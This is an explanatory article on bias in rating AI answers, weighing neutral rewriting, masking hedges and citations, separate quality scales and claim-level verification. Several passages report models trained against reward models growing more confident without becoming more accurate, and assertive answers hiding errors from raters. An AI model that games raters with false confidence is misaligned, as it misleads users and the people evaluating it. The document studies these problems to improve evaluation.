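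Rewriting sometimes fails to correct grading errors because style isn't their main cause. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student maths solutions that a model judge had misgraded by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge still misgraded 64 of them by at least two points because it had trouble following the students' reasoning.

For model judges that strongly favour markdown, Soumik recommends normalising the format before judging, or else an explicit instruction to disregard it.

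### The missing experiment with human raters

No published study appears to have randomly shown raters either the original or a neutral version of the same AI answers and measured how often they approved wrong ones, so the effect of neutral rewriting on false approvals is unknown. *LLM or Human?* (2026) has a similar design, in which people rated original, model-edited and model-written abstracts of the same research papers, but it measured trust and perceived quality, not whether people accepted false claims.

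The best randomized evidence comes from outside AI. In *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), professional editors made 30 economics papers by PhD students easier to read. The students checked that the edits had kept their meaning, and Feld, an economist, confirmed that the technical content was unchanged. Thirty economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. None saw both versions of a paper or knew that some had been edited.

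The economists rated the edited papers 0.2 standard deviations higher for overall quality, or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They also estimated that they would be 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept the edited papers for a conference. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, which is closer to the pace of paid rating than to that of full peer review. Presentation can therefore influence expert judgements of substance even when the content stays the same. It is less clear whether the economists were wrong to be influenced, and Feld and colleagues regard good writing as part of a paper's quality.

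The gain was 0.29 standard deviations for the worse-written half of the papers and a statistically insignificant 0.12 for the rest, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance. If raters of AI answers behave similarly, neutral rewriting will raise the ratings of clumsy answers as well as lower those of polished ones. It should reduce the false approval rate when wrong answers are the more polished ones, but it could increase the rate when wrong answers are badly written, because raters may lose a useful warning.

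### What rewriting costs

Rewriting is cheap if a model does it. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 film reviews rewritten twice, about a quarter of a cent per review, while Feld's editors spent six hours on each paper. Checking that the claims haven't changed is harder to automate, because a model that silently corrects an error while rewriting may also miss the correction when checking. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) used a model instructed to preserve the meaning of the claims it polished, and still had four specialists check 282 of the results by hand.

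If the rewriter changes a claim in 5% of answers, independently of one another, nearly 10% of the pairs that raters compare will contain at least one altered answer. A developer who doesn't check the rewrites for changed claims could replace a bias towards polish with a comparable amount of error, some of it favouring the weaker answer.

The rewriter also has its own style. If it comes from the same family as one of the answering models, it may barely change that model's answers and heavily rework the other's. In a related case, Chen, Wang and colleagues removed DeepSeek-V3 from their panel of judges because it had written the text the panel would judge. Randomly assigning answers to several rewriters would spread such biases but make the text less uniform.

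Another drawback is that raters judge a text no user will read. The developer usually wants to train the model that wrote the original, and so must attach the rating to the original. Raters who saw only the rewrite can't report that the original was one long block of text, or that its numbered list made the steps easy to follow. Training on such ratings alone would do little to make a model write clearly.

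Defenders of neutral rewriting can reply that one group of raters could judge the neutral versions for correctness while another judges the originals for clarity and tone. The developer would then decide how much each score should count. This would recover the information about presentation that rewriting removes, but it requires a second set of ratings and doesn't stop the rewriter from correcting errors before raters check for correctness.

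## Hiding confidence, hedges and citations from raters

Masking deletes or covers chosen cues in an answer and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged, so it is less likely than full restyling to correct an error by accident.

A developer might mask confident phrasing ("I'm certain"), hedges ("I'm not sure, but") or citations, including links and reference lists. Masking these cues in "I'm fairly sure that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach [3]" leaves "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach." The word "can" has to stay because it describes ibuprofen, not the model's knowledge.

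A program could find many expressions of confidence and doubt from a list. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compiled 76 expressions of certainty and 105 of uncertainty from models' answers. They needed six rounds of manual checking to get their pattern matching above 90% accuracy, so a masking program built this way would still make some mistakes.

The argument for masking confidence assumes that raters reward answers that sound sure, and that a model can sound sure whether or not it is right. If raters can't see the confidence, the argument goes, they can't reward it, so training won't encourage more of it.

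### Raters penalise doubt more than they reward certainty

Zhou and colleagues searched four preference datasets, most of them rated by people, for expressions of certainty and hedges. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of preferred answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, so raters did not seem to favour them. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

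The raters may have had good reason, since hedged answers tend to be less accurate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers.

A fairer test adds a hedge without changing the claim. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged 100 answers against reference answers. Three saw plain versions, three saw confident versions and three saw hedged versions, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. Phrasing made almost no difference when people had the correct answer in front of them. Raters without a reference answer may be more easily swayed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) varied how assertive answers sounded and found that assertiveness distorted people's judgements of factual errors.

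Models were less consistent than the nine people. GPT-4o, now an old model, also had the reference answers, but it accepted 92.7% of another model's correct answers when they were stated plainly and only 73.7% when they contained a hedge.

Reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers and scored them with five reward models. All five favoured wrong answers without the hedge over the same answers with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured high stated confidence regardless of an answer's quality.

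The evidence that raters reward explicit certainty is mixed. There is stronger evidence, especially from reward models, that hedging lowers scores, so masking hedges would probably matter more than masking expressions of certainty.

### Confidence is cheap

The second premise has better support. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging separated wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

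Training can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more of the open-ended factual questions wrong. Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. Masking cues from raters may carry the same risk, because removing the reward for one cue can push training towards another.

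### Hidden cues can still affect the reward

Deleting hedges or confident phrases doesn't make an answer neutral, because people can take a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on both confident openings and plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

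Deleting "I'm not sure, but" makes a tentative answer sound confident, though deleting "I'm certain" may change little. A developer could instead cover the phrase with a grey bar, so that raters know something is missing. Both answers would need a bar, because a bar on only one would become a cue.

A reward model that reads the original texts can also learn to penalize hedges from raters who never saw them. Suppose masked raters judge correctness perfectly, and each pair contains one hedged and one unhedged answer, with the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* (64.0% for hedged answers and 40.2% for unhedged ones). If the errors are independent, only the unhedged answer is right in 38% of pairs (0.598 × 0.640), and only the hedged answer is right in 14% (0.360 × 0.402). The unhedged answer therefore wins about 73% of the pairs in which just one is right. Two answers to the same question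 often share errors, so the real figure would differ, but unhedged answers would probably still win more often.

To prevent this, the developer would have to mask the reward model's text too. Fein and colleagues did something similar inside the reward model by removing the direction in its internal activations that distinguished hedged answers from unhedged ones, which requires no change to what raters see. Afterwards, a reward model tended to favour the unhedged version of an answer when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

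### A calibrated hedge is content

The main objection to hiding a model's confidence from raters is that they can no longer reward honest uncertainty. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 in 100 of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Readers can use a calibrated model's hedges to decide which claims to check.

Zhou and colleagues measured how useful confident phrases and hedges can be. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When confident phrases accompanied only correct answers and hedges only wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong, and participants made the right choice in 76% of those 20 rounds. The phrasing was accurate again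 in the next 30 rounds, but participants made the right choice in only 86% of them.

An AI's own hedges don't always fall on its mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first added hedges to exactly the turns in which an AI collaborator was wrong. People's acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns went from 79% to 74%, a statistically insignificant change. These figures imply that d′, a measure of how well people distinguished correct turns from wrong ones, rose from about 0.58 to 1.06. When the hedges instead came from the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of 42 fell on correct turns, and people became no better at distinguishing the two.

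Masking such unreliable hedges would cost raters little information. It would also leave the model with no incentive to make them more reliable.

### Two answers with different confidence

Suppose a model answers 100 difficult questions about capital cities, gets 70 right, and has no way to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. For each question, it writes two answers that name the same city. Answer A adds "I'm about 70% sure" and answer B adds "I'm certain".

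Hiding the stated confidence makes the two answers identical, so raters can't reward either the accurate 70% or the false certainty. Raters who see the confidence can reward either, and those who can't check the city may choose the answer that sounds more certain.

Raters who look up every city may not help much. They could reasonably choose B on the 70 questions where the city is right, because certainty is more useful there, and A on the other 30. B would win 70% of the votes and score higher, although A describes the model's reliability correctly. Every vote counts equally, so a small advantage for B on a right answer counts as much as a large advantage for A on a wrong one.

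### Judging the claim first and the confidence afterwards

A two-stage protocol could address the objection. Raters first judge whether the claim is correct without seeing the stated confidence. After they submit the verdict, the interface reveals the confidence and a program scores it.

One suitable measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

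$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower is better. For the capital cities, the scores are:

| | City is right (70 questions) | City is wrong (30 questions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, 70% sure | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Answer B, certain | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A now does better, because the score penalises B heavily for being certain and wrong. If q is the share of claims that are right, the average score is

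$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true share, so overstating or understating confidence doesn't improve a model's score. The second term depends on how reliable the answers are. The Brier score therefore measures knowledge as well as calibration, and a developer who wants to measure only calibration would need to separate the two terms.

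The score also depends on the raters' verdicts. If the model is right about 70 of the 100 cities, a lenient rater who approves 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones would approve 78 of its answers. Scored against those verdicts, the model would do best by stating 78% confidence, so it would learn to predict approval instead of truth. Scoring confidence only on questions with independently established answers would avoid this.

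The protocol also needs a numerical confidence to score. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) makes models return an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in separate fields, so the confidence would be easy to withhold from raters. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) collected people's numerical interpretations of models' verbal hedges in seven languages. A developer could use such data to convert "probably" into a range of probabilities.

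Neither method guarantees a stable confidence number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence depends partly on how the answer is written, and recommends checking confidence under the prompt that will be used in practice. In a long answer, confidence may also vary between claims, so each claim needs its own verdict and confidence number.

The second stage should add little rater time, since a program does the scoring. The first stage may add more if raters previously only chose the better answer, because raters must judge whether each claim is right before the Brier score can be computed.

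The two-stage protocol is still a proposal. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the Brier score to evaluate models' stated confidence, but it involves no raters, and its two stages first let a model decline to answer and then force it to guess. Studies have tested how hedges affect reliance and judgement, but not whether masking them improves ratings. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether raters saw expressions of confidence and compared their false approval rates.

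### Hiding citations or making raters open them

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had human raters compare answers from a web-browsing version of GPT-3 with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the team removed all citations and references from the model's answers to make their origin less obvious. Raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time.

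The team trusted a different comparison more, in which raters saw references and preferred the model's answers to those of trained human writers 56% of the time. This was partly because people find it hard to judge factual accuracy without references. The masking also did not fully hide which answers came from the model, because its writing style still differed from that of Reddit users.

A developer might still want to hide citations because visitors to Search Arena, a public voting site for models that search the web, seemed to reward relevant and irrelevant citations almost equally. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model to check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 in the voting formula and irrelevant ones 0.27. These are correlations, and the citations may have accompanied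 other qualities that people liked.

In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues turned off inline citations "to avoid vote bias" and compared a model with web search against the same model without it. The version with search won 143 of 544 contests, the version without it won 156, and the rest were ties. Neither they nor Nakano's team showed another group of raters the same answers with the citations visible, so the effect of masking is unknown.

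Experts seem less impressed by irrelevant citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for questions about scientific literature, reports that its expert raters clearly preferred citations that supported the attached claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, made by 102 researchers with access to the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

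In a smaller set of 169 expert comparisons, mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list lowered an answer's chances of being preferred by 10.1 points per standard deviation. Four model judges showed no comparable penalty. The judges did react when Hou and colleagues scrambled the titles in the reference list or changed the years, but much less when the researchers swapped the links so that titles pointed to the wrong pages. The judges could not open the links.

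These results favour making raters open the sources over hiding the citations. Hiding citations stops irrelevant ones from winning votes, but it also prevents raters from discovering that they are irrelevant. Hou and colleagues recommend clear criteria for judging citations and tools that show the relevant passages. However, the expert results are correlational, and the experts differed from Search Arena's visitors in both knowledge and task. Raters who had access to a source also may not have read it.

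## Rating correctness, helpfulness and style separately

Rewriting and masking change the text that raters see. A developer can also leave the text unchanged and ask raters to score correctness, helpfulness and style separately, rather than choose the better answer.

Separate scores are attractive because they let the developer decide how much each quality counts. When raters give a single verdict, each of them decides how far a neat layout makes up for a doubtful fact, and the developer never learns what they decided. Suppose answer A is right but clumsy and deserves 4 out of 4 for correctness and 1 for style, while answer B is wrong but polished and deserves 1 and 4. If correctness counts for 70% of the total and style for 30%, A gets 3.1 and B gets 1.9.

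This works only if the correctness score measures correctness, and the halo effect may prevent that. If clumsy wording lowers A's correctness score to 3 and polish raises B's to 2, the totals become 2.4 for A and 2.6 for B, and the wrong answer wins. Let C be the correctness score that a rater free of halo would give, S the style score, and h the number of points that each point of style adds to the correctness score. With weights w for the two scales, the total is

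$$w_C\,(C + hS) + w_S\,S = w_C\,C + (w_S + h\,w_C)\,S$$

In the example, h is two-thirds, so even if a developer ignored the style score, style would count two-thirds as much as correctness in the total. The developer could cancel the halo by giving the style score a negative weight, but would need to know h to do so, and measuring h requires answers whose correctness someone has established independently.

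A high correlation between two scales doesn't prove a halo effect, because a model that writes well may also get more facts right. Better evidence comes from changing one quality while holding the other fixed, or from comparing raters' scores with those of someone who has checked the answers.

### Ten kinds of error and one overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did both, with models that are now obsolete. Their first experiment used 900 texts, most of them by four language models and the rest by people. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers answered yes or no to whether each text contained each of ten kinds of error:

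- factual errors
- misreporting information from the request
- self-contradiction
- irrelevant material
- ignoring the requested format or length
- refusing a reasonable request
- repetition
- bad grammar or spelling
- harmful content
- acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do

A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score. Six of the ten kinds had some effect. Refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misreported information lowered it much less. The other four kinds were the rarest, so the data could hardly have revealed an effect.

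The second group could penalise only the errors they noticed, so the low weight on factual errors doesn't mean they thought truth unimportant. The first group missed errors too, which would make the estimated effect smaller than the real one. Whatever the reason for the low weight, a reward model trained on these overall scores would learn to avoid refusals far more strongly than false statements.

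To test whether raters could judge each quality separately, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a text with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The replacement was irrelevant but should have been no more likely to contain false statements. They told raters to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said", and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still pass. Raters rightly marked these texts as less relevant and didn't mark them as more repetitive or worse formatted, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory.

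Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression that a response is bad and then expect to find errors in it. Some raters may instead have misunderstood the question, since a description of the wrong camera is, in a sense, false about the right one. That explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Assertive answers hide errors

Their second experiment varied tone, using hidden instructions to make the models answer cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers again checked the answers for errors, and the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

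| Tone | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowd raters reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. Tone affected these ratings even though the raters had a separate question about factual accuracy and instructions to check claims on Google or Wikipedia.

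The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they come from about 60 answers for each tone. The people who produced the percentages also knew what they were testing. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the crowd reported more errors in them than in the assertive answers.

Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either, because raters don't need outside knowledge to notice repetition. The researchers found it in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while the crowd raters found it in 1.2%. For answers written without instructions about tone, the figures were much closer, at 5.1% and 3.2%.

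Haste probably contributed. Raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers for errors, twice what they earned for giving the pair overall scores. At the median pay of about £13 an hour, 60 pence covers less than three minutes of work, which is little time to go online and check the claims in two answers.

Raters who had checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end. Their overall scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the scores of raters who never saw the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist influenced the overall scores. If so, a developer who wants raters to care about facts could ask about facts first. But the raters who used the checklist supplied both the error marks and the overall scores, while the other group's overall scores were compared with error marks made by different people. One person's two judgements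 would tend to match more closely than two people's, even if the checklist had no effect.

Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so training on them might make a model more assertive. There was slight evidence of this in Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF and which sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. However, the two models differed in too many other ways to show that RLHF was the cause.

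### Separate ratings helped a model judge but not crowd raters

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested the method directly by comparing separate ratings with a single verdict on the same deliberately flawed answers. With a single verdict, answers containing factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Wu and Aji then had the judges compare the answers on each quality separately, and gave each model an Elo rating for each quality. Elo, a system from chess, turns wins and losses into strength scores, as the Bradley-Terry model does. Judging each quality separately significantly improved the verdicts of model judges, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of crowd raters.

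A likely reason for the difference is that a separate question redirects raters' attention without giving them knowledge they lack. A model judge may have the relevant fact stored but fail to use it when asked for an overall preference. A crowd worker who doesn't know the fact and doesn't look it up has to judge mostly by how the answer reads. If this is right, separate scales should help people more when they are experts or have a reference answer. An insignificant result doesn't rule out a small benefit for crowd workers, but a developer who saw only the results for model judges would have expected a much larger one.

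### A separate task for each quality

In a stricter version of the method, raters score each quality in a separate task and see only the information they need for that task. Raters scoring fluency, for example, don't see the facts, so factual errors can't affect their scores.

The organisers of the E2E challenge, a competition for programs that turn data into text, used this design. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes how 21 systems received facts about a restaurant, such as its name, price range and customer rating, and wrote a short recommendation. Crowd workers compared texts from five systems at a time using RankME, a 2018 method in which raters score each text relative to a reference text. A text twice as good as the reference gets twice its score.

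For overall quality, workers saw the facts beside the texts and considered grammar, fluency and adequacy together. For naturalness, the organisers hid the facts and asked only whether a native speaker could have produced the text.

The two rankings differed greatly for some systems. Sheff2 ranked first of the 21 systems for naturalness but shared last place for quality. In one case, the facts described a coffee shop called Clowns, close to All Bar One, with a middling customer rating. Sheff2 wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The sentence reads naturally, but it names the wrong kind of business and leaves out the rating. In a further task, workers compared texts with the facts and judged only 26% of Sheff2's texts to be complete and free of added information, compared with 74% for the best systems.

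A single combined score could have hidden how well Sheff2 wrote and how much it left out. Systems don't always rank very differently on separate tasks, though. Slug, which ranked first for quality, also came second or third for naturalness.

It is unclear how much of this came from hiding the facts, because the challenge had no group of workers who rated both qualities on one form. Dušek and colleagues do cite earlier studies for the claim that separate tasks reduce the correlation between the two ratings. Anyone with the list of facts could also find Sheff2's omissions easily, but people who rate a chatbot's answers seldom have such a list.

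The design also protects the fluency score better than the correctness score. A developer can hide the facts from raters who judge fluency, but raters who judge correctness have to read the prose because it contains the claims. The correctness score most needs protection when the goal is to train a truthful model. To protect it, developers would need to give raters a neutral rewrite of the answer or a list of its claims to judge one at a time.

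### When fluency and accuracy move together

Machine translation has a longer history with separate scales. Raters traditionally scored a translation for fluency and for *adequacy*, meaning how fully it conveys the original. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 study by Banchs and others that found a correlation of 0.69 between the two. A correlation of that size means the scores shared a little under half of their variation. Sai and colleagues see the correlation as a justification for the decision by WMT, the field's main annual competition, to move to a single score for overall quality.

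The shared variation could come from a halo effect or from better translation systems being both more fluent and more accurate, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. More than half of the variation isn't shared, and some of that may be the useful part, reflecting cases such as a smooth sentence that reverses the original's meaning.

Sai and colleagues compared pairs of scales in six kinds of text generation and found that most correlations were moderate (0.3 to 0.5) or lower. For text written from data, the correlation between fluency and coverage of the data was very low. They conclude that one score isn't enough for such tasks.

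The contrast with translation is smaller than it looks because the statistics differ. The translation result of 0.69 is a Pearson correlation, while the other correlations are Kendall correlations, which compare the order of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.69 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.48, which would put the translation result near the top of the moderate range reported for the others.

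### The HelpSteer scales

For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the chip company NVIDIA had about 200 raters in the United States score 37,120 chatbot answers. The raters used a single form with separate scales from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 answers.

The next version, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used stronger models and about 1,000 raters. At least three people scored each answer, and the final dataset has 21,362 answers. The table shows agreement as weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

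| Scale | What it covers | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | All relevant facts, without errors | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Consistent and clear expression | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | How much expertise it takes to write | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

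In the first dataset, the four scales together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness had a correlation of 0.8525 with helpfulness, so it alone would explain 72.7%. Coherence was also fairly closely related to helpfulness, but it and the other two scales explained almost nothing beyond what correctness did.

In HelpSteer2, the correctness and helpfulness scores were nearly interchangeable. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models made almost every answer coherent, so helpfulness depended on whether the facts were right. The definitions also overlap, since a correct answer must include all relevant facts, which usually makes it helpful.

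Raters' mistakes also seem to spread from one scale to the other. With agreement of 0.79 between individual raters, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92. If raters erred independently on the two scales, the averages could not correlate much above 0.92, but they correlated at 0.943. The calculation is rough, because the team kept only the scores that agreed best. The cause may be a halo effect, or raters who wrongly believed an answer was false may have reasonably given it a low score for helpfulness too.

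By contrast, raters agreed moderately well about verbosity, and in HelpSteer2 it had almost no relation to helpfulness, although voters in chatbot arenas tend to reward length. A separate scale works better for verbosity because raters are describing an answer's length, which anyone can see, rather than judging its quality. The training course and detailed guidelines may also have taught raters not to reward length.

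### From five scores to one reward

A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 predicts all five scores for an answer. Training the language model takes a single number, so Wang and colleagues combined three of them:

$$\text{reward} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

An answer that scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence gets a total of 6.5, while one that scores 3, 2 and 4 gets 5.35, so two extra points for correctness outweigh one for coherence. Complexity and verbosity do not affect the total. The team picked the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score.

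Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately stops a reward model from confusing length with quality. A later paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), gives this little support. It compares a reward model trained on all five scales with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness-only model scored slightly higher on RewardBench (93.0 against 92.4), and the five-scale model did better only on hard chat questions (85.5 against 84.2).

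RewardBench doesn't specifically test whether polish can inflate a reward model's scores, so the extra scales may have had a benefit that the benchmark didn't measure. But scores that are nearly copies of each other can't add much, and predicting them all complicates training. NVIDIA dropped the extra scales from its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Each of its more than 40,000 samples has one overall preference, from "much better" to "much worse", with a justification of a sentence or two.

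### Clinicians' preferences and safety scores

Separate scores matter more when a mistake could injure someone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) analyzes data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate chatbots' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, where a negative score means a clinically meaningful failure.

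For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers had the scores that the same clinician gave to both answers.

| | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer scored higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| Both scored the same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Preferred answer scored lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' study, clinicians preferred the safer answer in 93% of comparisons where the harmlessness scores differed, and the more accurate answer in 97% of those where the accuracy scores differed. The paper nevertheless concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety, emphasising that the preferred answer was no safer than the other in 46.0% of all comparisons. Most of those cases were ties. When two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose on other grounds, and preferring the clearer one does no harm.

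These percentages may make the clinicians' choices look safer than they were. A clinician who has decided that an answer is better may then give it a higher safety score, which would hide some cases where the preferred answer was more dangerous. Finding those cases would require one group of clinicians to choose between answers and another to score their safety.

The researchers also tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, on a measure where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551. A group they call surface features, made up of an answer's length and the clinicians' own scores for clarity and completeness, reached 0.588. But completeness isn't really a surface feature in medicine, because an answer that omits a warning sign may be dangerous.

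All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups mostly predicted the same choices. By subtraction, adding the surface features to the safety scores raised the figure by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raised it by 0.143. Either the better answers tended to be better in every way, or one overall impression influenced all the scores.

The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. This gap could be due to case difficulty, because clinicians did not rate the models on identical cases. Different specialties chose different models, and some models got more of the difficult questions about medical images.

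Elhassan and colleagues propose using the separate scores as a veto. If a clinician prefers one answer but gives the other a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, the vote goes to the other answer. Unlike a weighted sum, the veto doesn't let enough clarity make up for a small loss of safety. At the rates in the table, it would reverse at most about 6% of votes. It depends on clinicians giving the dangerous answer a lower safety score, so it can't correct a vote when polish has influenced both the preference and the safety score.

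### When a separate scale adds information

Rating two qualities separately adds information only if they don't always rise and fall together. HelpSteer2's answers averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so that scale could do little to distinguish them. Some E2E systems wrote smoothly but left out facts, while others covered the facts in stiff prose, so each scale could measure differences that the other missed. A developer whose models all write fluently learns little from a fluency scale, but might learn something from a scale for length or formatting.

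Raters also need a way to judge each quality independently of the others. Correctness, unlike length, often isn't visible on the page, so a crowd worker with under three minutes and no reference answer may score correctness and style from the same impression. The form then looks more rigorous than a single vote but contains much the same information. A separate correctness score is more credible when raters know the subject or have a reference answer or the sources.

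A developer can measure the halo effect before relying on the scores by having different raters score plain and polished versions of the same answers for correctness. If scores vary as much as they did in HelpSteer2, about 280 ratings of each version would usually be enough to detect a shift of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

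## Judging an answer claim by claim

A developer can split an answer into short claims and have raters judge them one at a time, which removes most of the well-written prose around the claims. If raters are only asked a separate question about correctness, they still read the claims in that prose.

An *atomic claim* is a short statement that conveys a single piece of information. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) lists four properties of such a claim: it can't be divided further without losing meaning, it is faithful to the original text, it can be verified, and it can be judged without the surrounding sentences. How finely to divide a text is partly a matter of taste. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example of a woman who won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. That could be one claim or three, about the medal, the event and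 the date.

### From a paragraph to a score

The procedure has four steps. A person or a model splits the answer into claims, then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, usually by replacing words such as "it" and "she" with names. Raters judge each claim, and a formula combines their verdicts.

Take this chatbot answer about the Eiffel Tower:

> **A Timeless Icon.** The majestic Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the centrepiece of that year's World's Fair. Gustave Eiffel's company built it from steel, and it reigned as the tallest structure on Earth until the Empire State Building took the record. The original permit ran for only 20 years, but the tower's value as a radio mast saved it from demolition.

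| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | Correct |
| The Eiffel Tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair. | Correct |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower. | Correct |
| The Eiffel Tower is a steel structure. | Wrong (it is wrought iron) |
| The Eiffel Tower was once the tallest structure on Earth. | Correct |
| The Empire State Building took the height record from the Eiffel Tower. | Wrong (the Chrysler Building did, in 1930) |
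| The Eiffel Tower's original permit ran for 20 years. | Correct |
| The Eiffel Tower's value as a radio mast saved it from demolition. | Correct |

The heading and the word "majestic" drop out because they assert nothing that a rater could check. The usual score is the share of claims that are correct:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

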